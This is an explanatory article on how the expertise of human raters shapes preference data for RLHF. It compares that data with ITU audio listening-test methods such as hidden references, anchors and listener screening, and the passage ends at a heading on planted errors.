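# How rater expertise shapes human preference data for generative models

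## How human judgments become a training signal

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or code. Developers first train them on very large collections of existing material. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. This training gives a model a wide range of abilities, but the model also tends to reproduce flaws in the material, including errors and abuse. Developers therefore add a stage in which people called raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) compare the model's outputs and say which is better. The records of their choices are preference data. The usual way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices, then train the generative model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

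Raters are asked to compare outputs partly because, as Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. Comparisons also work for goals that nobody knows how to put into a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. In their experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Paid contractors, given a task description of a sentence or two, took three to five seconds per choice. The paper describes its raters as non-experts, but expertise hardly matters for judging a backflip, since anyone can see whether the robot landed on its feet.

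Much of what models now produce is harder to judge at a glance. Developers increasingly use programs to check outputs where they can, for example by matching answers or running tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible and using learned reward models for the rest, such as open-ended helpfulness. Language models also make some of the comparisons that people used to make, though Lambert describes the proportion as unknown for the latest systems. But human raters are still involved. In the 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among the jobs for which it engages workers.

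### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and well organized. It explains how to measure the syrup and when to call a doctor, and it gives the dose as 360 milligrams. Answer B gives the dose as 180 milligrams in two flat sentences. The usual dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so Answer B is right and the dose in Answer A is twice what it should be.

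A rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. Some interfaces also let the rater say how much better it is, for example on an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The dataset then contains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the other one shown, so both may be right or both wrong.

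*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

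Developers next train a reward model, usually by copying the language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They adjust the copy until it tends to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones. The reward model can learn only the distinctions present in those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn format but little about subtle truthfulness.

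In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the language model from learning to exploit quirks in the scores. Raters take no part in this step, which for InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. A contractor's choice about paracetamol can therefore affect answers that no person compared.

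### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of answers A and B, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. The probability rises to 88% for a gap of two points and 95% for a gap of three.

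The predicted choices depend only on the difference between two rewards. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0, so a single reward has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the best fit puts A's score about 1 point above B's. In practice, training adjusts the scores one batch of comparisons at a time, and a surprising choice moves them more than an expected one. When A is already a point ahead, a vote for B narrows the gap nearly three times as much as another vote for A widens it.

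*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the same pairs, without a separate reward model. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry rule, so it does not settle whose preferences count, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

### One formula for every rater

The formula represents the answers but not the rater, so a paediatric nurse's choice and a hurried student's choice enter it in the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, explain that this assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences. They add that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

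The standard model allows for random mistakes. Its formula gives probabilities, so the weaker answer can sometimes win, more often when the scores are close. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap in scores. Random mistakes favor both answers and roughly cancel over enough comparisons. But raters who don't notice the wrong paracetamol dose see a thorough answer next to a curt one, and most of them will probably pick the thorough one. Their mistakes all favor answer A and raise its fitted score, which can teach the trained model to write more answers like it.

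Researchers cannot recover the different kinds of rater from pairwise choices alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a proof that when raters differ, no finite dataset of pairwise choices can identify the mix of preferences behind it. Identifying that mix requires rankings of three or more answers. Even then, the rankings could at best separate groups of raters who choose differently, and someone would still have to find out which group was right about the dose.

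### Missed errors and differing tastes

Two raters compare the same two answers. The first does not know children's doses and picks A because it is clear and kind. The second, a nurse, also likes how A explains things but picks B because A's dose of 360 milligrams is wrong, an error the first rater missed.

Two other raters might not consider the dose at all. One picks A because they want the full explanation, and the other picks B because they want only a number. They disagree because they want different things, and whichever of them picks the correct answer does so by luck.

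Both disagreements appear in the dataset as one vote for A and one for B. Correcting the dose in answer A and asking everyone again would tell them apart, but ordinary data collection does not include this step. The nurse would switch to A, resolving the first disagreement, while the rater who wanted no chat would still pick B.

The two cases also call for opposite remedies. If the raters disagree because one missed an error, the nurse's vote should count and the other should not, at least on this question. If they disagree over taste, both votes should count, because throwing out either would train the model for one kind of reader. Coyne (2026) gives this distinction a philosophical basis in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, which describes three roles for raters. In the first, raters supply evidence about a fact, so developers should choose them for what they know. In the second, raters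 have a say because they represent the people who will live with the system, so developers should draw them at random from the population, regardless of expertise. In the third, raters stand in for the developers and extend the developers' own judgments to more cases. Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into its dimensions and deciding which role fits each one. For the paracetamol question, that would mean asking people who know doses about the dose and a broad sample of parents about the tone.

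How much real disagreement is of each kind? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went through two datasets in which several raters had judged every pair. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and on 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing several causes for each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
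|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people like, not from mistakes. That is a fair reading of the table and a good reason not to treat every dissenting vote as noise. But the figures almost certainly understate how often raters miss errors. The people sorting the disagreements could count only the errors they noticed, and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, errors can be hard to detect. The sample also consisted entirely of disagreements. If every rater misses the wrong dose and picks A, the pair counts as agreement and is left out of the sample.

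In a related effort, *VariErr NLI* (2024) collected an explanation with each label in a task where people judge how one sentence bears on another, then had annotators check whether the explanations were valid. This should catch slips and misread instructions, but it seems less likely to catch the first rater in the paracetamol case, who would write, truthfully, that answer A is clear and thorough. That rater can be careful and follow the instructions but still not know how much paracetamol a toddler can take. This lack of knowledge differs from the usual picture of annotation error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), an overview of how researchers treat disagreement, gives sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical trouble as its examples.

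### What counts as expertise

Expertise here means a demonstrated ability to detect the errors that matter in the task. Someone must have tested the rater, for instance by giving them a set of answers, some with doses known to be wrong, and counting how many of the errors they catch. An expert rater catches them reliably, and an untrained rater is anyone who has not shown this ability. These labels apply only to the task tested, so the same person can be an expert on children's doses and untrained on drug interactions.

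Credentials are not the same as expertise. A rater with a medical degree is more likely to question the 360 milligram dose, but a psychiatrist who last treated a toddler as a student might miss it, and a parent with no degree and three children might notice it. Many studies still define experts by job title or qualification because a certificate is easier to check than a skill. Taste is also separate from expertise. An editor may have strong, well-trained views on which answer reads better, and many readers may share them, but those views have no bearing on whether the dose is right.

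Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors for the InstructGPT project, but not for expertise in the subjects they would judge. They tested for sensitivity to harmful content and for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. A high agreement score is evidence that a contractor can spot a wrong paracetamol dose only if the researchers know the right one. The researchers also told contractors in general to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, which works when a question looks hard, but a friendly answer about paracetamol does not. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but this doesn't show expertise, because two people who both miss an error also agree. A second group, hired without screening, agreed slightly more often, at about 77%.

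### Audio as a starting point

Studying expertise in this sense requires material whose errors are known. People often disagree about where the errors are in a chatbot's open-ended answer, but they are easier to identify in compressed audio. Engineers who compress a recording to make the file smaller still have the original, so any audible difference between the two is damage from the compression. They can also include an unlabelled copy of the original (a hidden reference) among the versions to be rated and check whether the listener can identify it.

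Audio engineers also had to choose raters, long before anyone trained a chatbot. Practised listeners can hear some compression faults that most people can't, so a company that tested only with unpractised listeners could ship a product with faults that its more careful customers would hear. Audio engineers have spent decades writing formal rules for who may judge, what they should hear and when to discard their answers.

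## How listening tests use hidden references, anchors and trained panels

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for broadcasting and telephony, publishes many of these rules. Engineers use them mostly to test codecs, programs that compress sound by discarding detail people are unlikely to hear. Listeners judge whether a codec has discarded too much, and the kind of test they take depends on whether the faults are barely audible or clear to anyone.

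### BS.1116 and faults at the edge of hearing

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), or BS.1116, describes a test for codecs with faults so small that listeners would miss them without strict control of the test. Listeners take the test one at a time, and each can play three versions of the same clip, labelled A, B and C. A is always the original. Either B or C is the original again (the hidden reference), and the other has been through the codec. The order of B and C is random in each trial, and nobody who deals with the listener can reveal it.

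The listener switches between the three as often as they like, then grades B and C against A on this scale, using one decimal place:

| Grade | What the listener hears |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | No difference from the original |
| 4.0 | A difference that doesn't bother them |
| 3.0 | A difference that bothers them a little |
| 2.0 | A difference that plainly bothers them |
| 1.0 | A difference that bothers them a great deal |

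In each trial, exactly one version should get a 5.0. ITU introduced this rule because some cautious listeners who hear a tiny fault would otherwise avoid committing themselves by giving two 5.0s.

A listener may prefer the processed version to the original, perhaps because the codec has removed some hiss. The change still counts as an impairment, and the listener should grade the processed version between 4.0 and 4.9. RLHF has no original to compare outputs with, so it can't set aside a rater's taste in this way.

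Engineers then subtract the hidden reference's grade from the processed version's grade and analyze the difference. Suppose a codec has a faint but audible fault. One listener hears it and gives the processed version 4.7 and the hidden reference 5.0 every time, a difference of −0.3. Another listener can't hear it and has to guess, giving 5.0 to one version and 4.7 to the other. This listener's grades for the processed version average about 4.85, which alone would suggest a slightly more lenient judge. But the hidden reference also averages about 4.85, so the difference is close to zero. Engineers can use these differences to decide whose data to keep. ITU warns against running statistics on the separate grades, because listeners who know that one version is the original do not grade the two independently.

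The other rules are meant to ensure that any difference comes from the codec. People forget the details of a sound quickly, so clips usually last 10 to 25 seconds and switching between versions takes about 40 milliseconds. A session has at most 10 to 15 trials and lasts no more than half an hour, followed by a break at least as long as the session. The ITU also limits the room's size, echo and background noise.

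Listeners train before they grade. In ITU's model schedule, small groups spend up to three hours in the morning with the clips they will grade that afternoon. They can talk about the faults they notice, so a listener who has caught a faint noise before a drumbeat can point it out to the others. They may not discuss how they would grade a fault, so each listener decides alone how bad it is. ITU says this training can turn some people who start with low ability into experts for the purposes of the test.

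### Why BS.1116 admits only experts

The ITU says data on small impairments should come "exclusively from subjects who have expertise in detecting these small impairments". This matters more as codecs improve, because fewer people can hear the faults that remain. Someone who was expert enough for an older test may be guessing in a newer one, and those guesses add noise that can hide a difference other listeners hear.

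This makes the panel deliberately unrepresentative. The ITU does not primarily intend the results to be extrapolated to the general public. If 20 experts give a codec an average difference of −0.3, most people might hear nothing wrong with it.

Broadcasters care about faults that most of their audience can't hear because that audience will use the codec for years, on all kinds of programs and equipment. A demanding test is meant to reveal in days the faults that would otherwise emerge over those years. ITU's broader guide, *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019), addresses the objection that experts are too critical and that ordinary listeners represent the public better. It says that some non-experts become experts after long exposure to a fault, so experts give a better and quicker indication of the long-term result.

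That is a prediction about how audiences change, and the guide offers no data for it. It seems plausible for a fault that people hear every day, since they have many chances to learn its sound, but less so for one that occurs twice a year, which they may never learn to hear. ITU advises investigating how expert and non-expert opinions relate in cases of doubt, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

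### MUSHRA and faults that anyone can hear

Some services, such as radio stations that stream over slow connections, can't offer near-perfect sound, and their engineers want to know which compromise bothers listeners least. BS.1116 is poorly suited to this question because it compares each codec only with the original. Two bad codecs might both score about 2.0, even though anyone who heard them side by side would easily choose between them.

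ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes a test called MUSHRA, short for Multi Stimulus test with Hidden Reference and Anchor. The listener grades each version of a clip with a slider and can switch freely between the versions and a labelled original, the open reference. A test of eight codecs has 11 versions to grade, because the listener also grades a hidden reference and two anchors. ITU recommends no more than 12 versions, which leaves room for nine codecs.

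Clips last about 10 seconds. Listeners tend to judge longer clips by the beginning, the end, or whichever part they happen to replay. Grades run from 0 to 100, divided into five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent". Listeners usually form a rough impression, then rank the versions, then grade them.

An anchor is a copy of the clip that engineers have deliberately damaged in a standard way, using a low-pass filter to remove the sound above a chosen frequency. One anchor is cut off at 7 kHz and sounds dull, while the other is cut off at 3.5 kHz and sounds roughly like an old telephone call.

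Sporer and Dick, in *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, give an example with eight listeners, in which the versions under test had been through the same codec different numbers of times:

| Version | Average grade | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open reference | Not graded | Shows how good the clip can sound |
| Hidden reference | Close to 100 | Shows whether listeners recognize the original |
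| 7 kHz anchor | About 50 | Gives a known point in the middle of the scale |
| 3.5 kHz anchor | About 25 | Gives a known point near the bottom |
| Nine codec versions | From 92 down to 40 | The versions under test |

Without anchors, a grade of 40 would be hard to interpret. A listener who had heard only good codecs might give 40 to the worst of them, while one who had heard terrible codecs might give the same codec 80. The anchors in this example let readers tell that the worst version sounded better than the telephone-like anchor and somewhat worse than the dull one.

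The ITU warns engineers not to use anchors to rescale grades from one test to match another, and notes that the choice of anchor can affect the results. It prefers anchors that resemble the faults under test. A muffled clip is awkward to compare with speech from a codec that makes voices warble, because the listener has to decide how much warble is as bad as a given amount of muffling.

The hidden reference serves a different purpose in MUSHRA than in BS.1116, where faults are hard to hear and the hidden reference shows which listeners can detect them. In MUSHRA the faults are usually obvious, and the difficulty is weighing one kind against another. A listener who repeatedly gives the hidden reference a low grade has therefore missed an easy distinction, and ITU has a rule for excluding such listeners. Even a good listener can make this mistake, though, if one of the codecs is nearly as good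 as the original.

Before grading, MUSHRA listeners must complete training in which they hear every signal in the test and the full range of faults. The ITU says that training has proved important for reliable results, and that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to faults after frequent exposure. If this happened during the test, listeners would probably grade the last clips more harshly than the first. Training also shows them how bad the worst versions are, so they know how much of the scale to leave for those versions.

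Even for these obvious faults, ITU recommends experienced listeners because they give reliable results sooner. Ideally, grades should fall between 20 and 80. If most land above 80, the test may be invalid, and ITU lists inexperienced listeners and easy clips among the likely reasons.

### How experts choose the clips

Codecs do well on some sounds and badly on others. A codec that handles a choir well may smear the click of a castanet, adding a faint noise just before it called pre-echo. Even skilled listeners would miss this fault in a test that used only choirs.

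BS.1116 allows only critical material, the ITU's term for clips that put a codec under stress. No clip is critical for every codec, so engineers have to search again for each test. Both standards have a small group of skilled listeners choose the clips from a very broad range of recordings. This selection requires expertise for much the same reason the test does, since someone who can't hear pre-echo has no reason to pick the castanets. If the people choosing the clips overlook a fault, the panel may never get to hear it.

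The experts can choose anything a station might broadcast, but not artificial sounds designed to break a particular codec. The clips shouldn't be so gripping or so tiresome that listeners stop paying attention to the faults. The ITU suggests using about one and a half times as many clips as codecs, and at least five. Sporer and Dick's collection includes castanets, a glockenspiel, an accordion, and speech in English and German.

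The clips are hard to encode, so the grades reflect how a codec handles difficult audio. A codec with a poor grade may still sound fine for most of an evening's radio, and the test does not measure how often its faults would occur in ordinary listening.

### When a finding of no difference counts

Suppose 20 listeners take a BS.1116 test, and the differences between their grades for the coded clips and the hidden reference average zero. The coded audio may be as good as the original, or the clips may have been too easy to encode, the room too noisy or the listeners not expert enough to hear a difference.

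ITU therefore doesn't accept a finding of no difference until the engineers have shown that the test could have detected one. When several codecs seem perfect, the engineers may need to add trials with anchors that experts are known to hear and inexpert listeners to miss. They can mix these trials unpredictably with the rest. If every listener identifies the anchors correctly, the finding counts as evidence that the codec is as good as the original for those listeners. If any listeners fail, the engineers have to replace them, fix whatever else may have made the test less sensitive, and run it again.

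An anchor's flaws have to be about as hard to hear as the faults being tested for. If everyone can hear them, the anchor shows only that the listeners were paying attention and their equipment worked. Similarly, if raters find nothing wrong with a chatbot's advice on children's medicines, their verdict is weak evidence that the advice is sound until someone tests whether they notice a plausible wrong dose.

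A test can also miss a difference because too few people took part. In its guidance on MUSHRA, the ITU advises engineers to work out beforehand how many listeners they need to detect a difference of a given size. If they plan for a difference of five points and find none, they have evidence against a difference that large, but they can't rule out a difference of one point.

### Why about 20 listeners often suffice

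Under both standards, 20 listeners are often enough if the engineers control the test tightly. Panels can be this small partly because every member normally grades every version of every clip, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater. Panel members have also trained on the same material and work under the same conditions, which leaves less random variation to average out.

Sporer and Dick explain that the uncertainty in an average grade shrinks with the square root of the number of listeners, so halving it takes four times as many people. Suppose individual MUSHRA grades for one codec typically lie about 15 points from their average. The average is then uncertain by about 7 points either way with 20 listeners, and by about 3 with 80. A panel of 20 can therefore distinguish a codec that scores 40 from one that scores 70, but it may not distinguish 60 from 63.

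Screening can leave a small panel with too few listeners. Sporer and Dick had only nine in their own 2001 tests, before MUSHRA had its current screening rules, and when they later applied those rules, they had to reject several listeners' data. The example with nine codec versions kept eight listeners and also needed more to distinguish some of the versions.

The calculation assumes that the listeners can hear the fault. If nobody on the panel can hear pre-echo, adding 200 more people like them will only give a more precise estimate of no difference. ITU recommends bigger panels for nearly perfect codecs because many listeners will fail the screening and the engineers need enough of them to pass. A larger panel of experts also makes it easier to argue that the result holds for experts in general, although ITU says that, strictly, it holds only for those who took part.

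For general sound tests, where the rules are looser, ITU normally sets a minimum of ten expert listeners or 20 non-experts.

### Telephone speech and ordinary users

ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), or P.800, covers laboratory tests that telephone companies can use to learn how good a call will sound to callers. In its simplest listening test, people hear a short recording of speech without the original for comparison and rate it excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. Engineers convert these ratings to numbers from 5 to 1 and average them to get a mean opinion score.

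The listeners are ordinary telephone users, chosen at random. The rules exclude anyone who works on telephone quality or has recently taken part in a similar test, which can rule out people whose experience would qualify them for a BS.1116 panel.

These rules conflict only if both panels are supposed to answer the same question. A codec might add a faint pre-echo that experts notice and most callers don't. An archive storing irreplaceable recordings should rely on the experts, because it can't recover what the codec discards. A telephone company that wants to know whether callers will be satisfied should ask callers. In Coyne's terms, the experts supply evidence about a fact, and the callers speak for the system's future users.

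ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, or P.808, describes speech quality tests that people take online, wherever they are, on their own devices. A companion report, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), describes how to organize such tests. Participants first do a qualification task, which checks their ability, surroundings and equipment. A training task then gives them a sense of the scale. After that, they rate recordings in tasks that last a few minutes, with no more than about 20 recordings in a speech test.

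Engineers give up a lot of control this way. Participants may be wearing cheap headphones or have a television on in the next room, and many people with mild or even moderate hearing loss don't know they have it. These conditions would spoil a BS.1116 test, but here they are partly what the engineers want to study, since people make real calls under them. They can also distort the results. ITU reports that people who took a test on their phones tended to rate narrow-band speech, the kind an old telephone line carries, lower than people in a laboratory did. ITU presents the online method as a complement to laboratory tests.

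Since no supervisor is present, engineers also insert questions whose answers they already know. ITU calls these gold-standard questions and strongly recommends such checks, because some participants click through as fast as possible to collect their pay. Of the versions that researchers tried, one that used recordings with an encouraging message produced ratings closest to the laboratory's. These questions work well against carelessness, but an attentive, untrained listener can pass an easy one every time. They show that a participant can hear a subtle fault only if the fault in the question is equally subtle.

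## Measuring whether a rater can detect the error

Every trial in a BS.1116 test includes the hidden reference, so every trial has a right answer. Engineers can check afterwards whether each listener consistently identified the reference. ITU recommends this check even for people who have passed a hearing test or done well in an earlier experiment. Engineers may keep a listener's grades from one experiment and discard their grades from another.

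### The t-test in BS.1116

The check uses the differences between each listener's two grades (ITU calls them difference grades), which average near zero for a guesser and below zero for someone who hears the fault. But guessers can be lucky, so engineers need to know how far below zero an average must fall before luck becomes a poor explanation. ITU suggests a one-sided t-test:

t = mean / (s / √n)

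Here the mean is the listener's average difference grade, s is the standard deviation (how much the grades vary from trial to trial) and n is the number of trials. The test is one-sided because only a negative average shows that the listener found the fault.

Suppose Ana and Ben each complete ten trials with faint faults:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Difference grades | −0.4, −0.2, −0.6, 0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.1, −0.4, 0.2, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.3, −0.2, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 |
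| Mean | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.255 | 0.285 |
| t | −3.1 | 0.1 |

The ITU says there is no correct significance level but that researchers traditionally use 5%. At that level, a listener with ten trials passes if t is below −1.83. Ana passes easily, but Ben fails. He picked out the processed version in five of ten trials, the number expected from guessing.

A 5% level also means that about one guesser in 20 passes by luck. If a panel includes ten guessers, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

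If the test also includes three clips with damage that anyone would hear, and both listeners give them difference grades of −3.0, Ben's mean drops to −0.68 and his t to −1.84. The cut-off for 13 trials is −1.78, so Ben passes even though he still can't hear any of the faint faults. Ana's t weakens from −3.1 to −2.6 because three very large grades among ten small ones increase the standard deviation.

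The ITU therefore tells engineers to leave easy items out of the screening, such as those with an average difference grade between −2.0 and −4.0 across all listeners. Items whose flaws nobody can hear cause the opposite problem. Everyone guesses on them, which pulls real experts' scores towards zero, so engineers may leave those out too. The useful items are the ones that some listeners get right and others don't.

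Even with the right items, a listener can pass overall and still be guessing about the best codec in the test. ITU outlines a stricter procedure to catch this. Engineers set a limit, remove the trials where the listener heard larger differences, run the t-test again on the rest, and drop any listener who no longer passes. They can then repeat this with a tighter limit. ITU does not specify what the limits should be.

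This problem gets worse as codecs improve and fewer listeners can hear the faults that remain. A company that qualified its raters on last year's chatbot could have the same problem if this year's chatbot makes fewer and subtler mistakes.

### The MUSHRA cut-offs

In MUSHRA the faults are mostly obvious, so ITU uses simpler rules. Engineers exclude a listener who does either of these things on more than 15% of the clips:

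- grades the hidden reference below 90
- grades the mid-range anchor, the dull copy cut off at 7 kHz, above 90

In a test with ten clips, one such mistake is allowed and a second of the same kind rules the listener out.

The anchor rule has an exception for clips that the filter barely changes. A recording of a solo double bass has little sound above 7 kHz, so the filter may hardly change it, and a listener who gives the anchor 95 could be right. If more than a quarter of the listeners grade a clip's anchor above 90, ITU takes this as a sign that the filter did little damage, and engineers don't count that clip against any listener.

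These rules identify listeners who are careless, confused or unable to hear a large loss of treble. But passing them is little evidence that a listener can hear pre-echo, or can tell a codec that deserves 60 from one that deserves 70. ITU therefore also wants evidence of discrimination and reliability from listeners who grade the same items more than once. Discrimination is the ability to perceive differences between items, and reliability is how close a listener's repeated grades of the same item are.

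### eGauge and the noise floor

ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) describes a way to measure both, called eGauge (short for "expertise gauge"). It starts with an analysis of variance, which separates the variation in a listener's grades into differences between items and differences between repeats of the same item. Three ratios follow from this:

| Measure | What engineers divide | A high score means |
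|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The listener's variation between items, by their variation between repeats | The listener gives different items clearly different grades |
| Reliability | The panel's typical spread of grades, by the listener's variation between repeats | The listener gives the same item nearly the same grade again |
| Agreement | The panel's typical spread of grades, by the listener's distance from the panel's averages | The listener grades much like everyone else |

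Suppose Carla and Dev grade three codecs twice each:

| | Codec X | Codec Y | Codec Z | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80, 76 | 60, 64 | 40, 36 | 101 |
| Dev | 60, 62 | 61, 59 | 60, 60 | 0.5 |

Carla's grades change by four points between repeats, but this hardly matters because she grades the codecs so far apart. Dev gives everything about 60, and his grades barely change between repeats. His reliability score is therefore six times as high as Carla's, even though his grades contain no information about which codec is better.

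To set the minimum score, the software shuffles the labels on a listener's grades, so that a grade for codec X might now count as one for codec Z, and recalculates the ratios. It does this 150 times per listener. The shuffled grades show how well someone could score by grading at random, a level ITU calls the noise floor. Engineers keep only listeners who beat the noise floor on both discrimination and reliability. The chart also shows agreement, but engineers don't exclude anyone for a low agreement score.

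eGauge has a gap that the BS.1116 test doesn't. It leaves the hidden reference and the anchors out of the calculation, so it has no right answers to check against. If a listener graded the three codecs in exactly the reverse of Carla's order, giving Z about 80 and X about 40, both scores would be as good as hers. In BS.1116, someone who consistently mistook the original for the processed version would get a positive t and fail. With eGauge, engineers would have to notice the odd result on the agreement chart, or hope that the same listener also broke one of the MUSHRA rules.

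### Why agreement with the panel is a poor test

In BS.1116, ITU calls it "never justifiable" to drop the listeners whose grades are furthest from the panel's average, although this would be a simpler way to screen them.

Suppose 20 listeners test a codec that smears the sound of castanets. Nineteen of them can't hear the smear, and their difference grades average about zero. The other hears it and grades the codec −1.5. If raters are judged by their distance from the average, the only listener who heard the fault ranks worst on the panel. Removing this person would make the remaining grades agree closely, and engineers would report that the codec is as good as the original.

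The ITU observes that people are sensitive to different faults, so this could easily happen with a panel of real experts. The method is also somewhat circular, because the engineers don't yet know who can hear the fault and would decide who stays by using an average that includes the people who can't.

ITU applies this even to a hypothetical listener who picks out the processed version every time but always grades it 1.0, however faint the fault. Those grades look absurd next to everyone else's, but ITU says to keep them, because throwing out data for looking wrong lets experimenters shape the result to fit what they expected. With enough listeners, one odd person has little effect. Engineers who distrust the whole set of results have to run the experiment again with new listeners.

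The ITU's MUSHRA standard is slightly less strict and lets engineers use a grade's distance from the rest of the panel's to decide whether to investigate it. They find the range covered by the middle half of the grades for an item, and flag any grade that lies more than 1.5 times the width of that range beyond either end. Suppose most of the panel gives a codec between 52 and 67 and one listener gives it 20. The engineers check the recording of the session and ask the listener about the grade. They can delete it and report why if the headphones had come unplugged, but they keep it if the listener really thought the codec sounded that bad.

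People who collect preference data sometimes filter raters by agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject graded documents, and a separate team could exclude anyone for failed attention checks or low agreement with the others. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%, so the filtering did no visible harm. The harm would be greatest in a pool where only a few raters can see the errors, which is unlikely when the raters have degrees in the subject.

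Suppose the nurse from the paracetamol example is in a pool with four people who don't know children's doses. Of 100 comparisons, 30 depend on a medical error that only the nurse notices, and in each of those the other four prefer the answer with the error. Even if the nurse agrees with them on the other 70, the nurse agrees with the majority only 70% of the time. A cut-off of 75% agreement would remove the nurse and keep the other four.

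According to Coyne, the InstructGPT team used 75% as a soft cut-off for raters' agreement with the researchers. This check helps only if the researchers know the right answers. Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. It banned a few people whose work was very poor and hoped that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of checking.

Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong thing to check when raters represent the public, since the public doesn't agree. For questions of fact, though, Coyne treats agreement as a sign that raters are converging on the truth. That works when their mistakes are independent, because five people who guess separately are unlikely to land on the same wrong answer. It fails when raters have a shared blind spot, an error that most of the pool misses for the same reason.

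Many datasets don't even have a clear majority for a rater to agree with. In MultiPref, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair of answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts on a pair disagree 50.1% of the time, so the "expert majority" on about half the dataset depends on the tie-breaking rule.

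The case for filtering raters by agreement is mostly practical. It needs no known answers, and it will catch someone who clicks at random. BS.1116 doesn't need this filter because the hidden reference supplies a right answer in every trial. Preference data has known answers only if the people collecting it include comparisons that have them.

### Repeated pairs

The easiest addition is to show raters some pairs twice. The second showing should come much later, with the answers in the opposite order, to reveal raters who always pick the one on the left. This measures reliability the way eGauge does.

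*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design in a study where people rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. When raters saw the same pair again in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which work like a hidden reference because anyone who reports a difference is wrong. Although individual raters were consistent, they agreed with one another only moderately, so one kind of consistency doesn't imply the other.

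Preferences seem to be less steady than judgments of similarity. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Each comparison was between a chatbot answer that used personal information about them and one that didn't. They favored the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had originally called it "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their reward models only on the "much better" pairs.

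That is a small sample, and some raters may really have changed their minds, since how personal an answer should be is partly a matter of taste. But dropping weak preferences can discard evidence that a rater noticed an error, because a good rater may call an answer with one subtly wrong number only slightly worse.

The larger problem, as Dev illustrates, is that a rater can be consistently wrong. Someone who doesn't know children's doses will pick the friendly answer with 360 milligrams today, in three days, and with the order reversed, scoring perfectly on repeated pairs while missing the same error every time. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 scenarios about what a robot should do and gives more weight in its combined results to people who answer them more consistently. This is reasonable for a benchmark of social preferences, where the aim is to reduce noise without overruling anyone's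 taste. For drug doses, the same method could give the most weight to raters who consistently miss the error.

### Planted errors and d′

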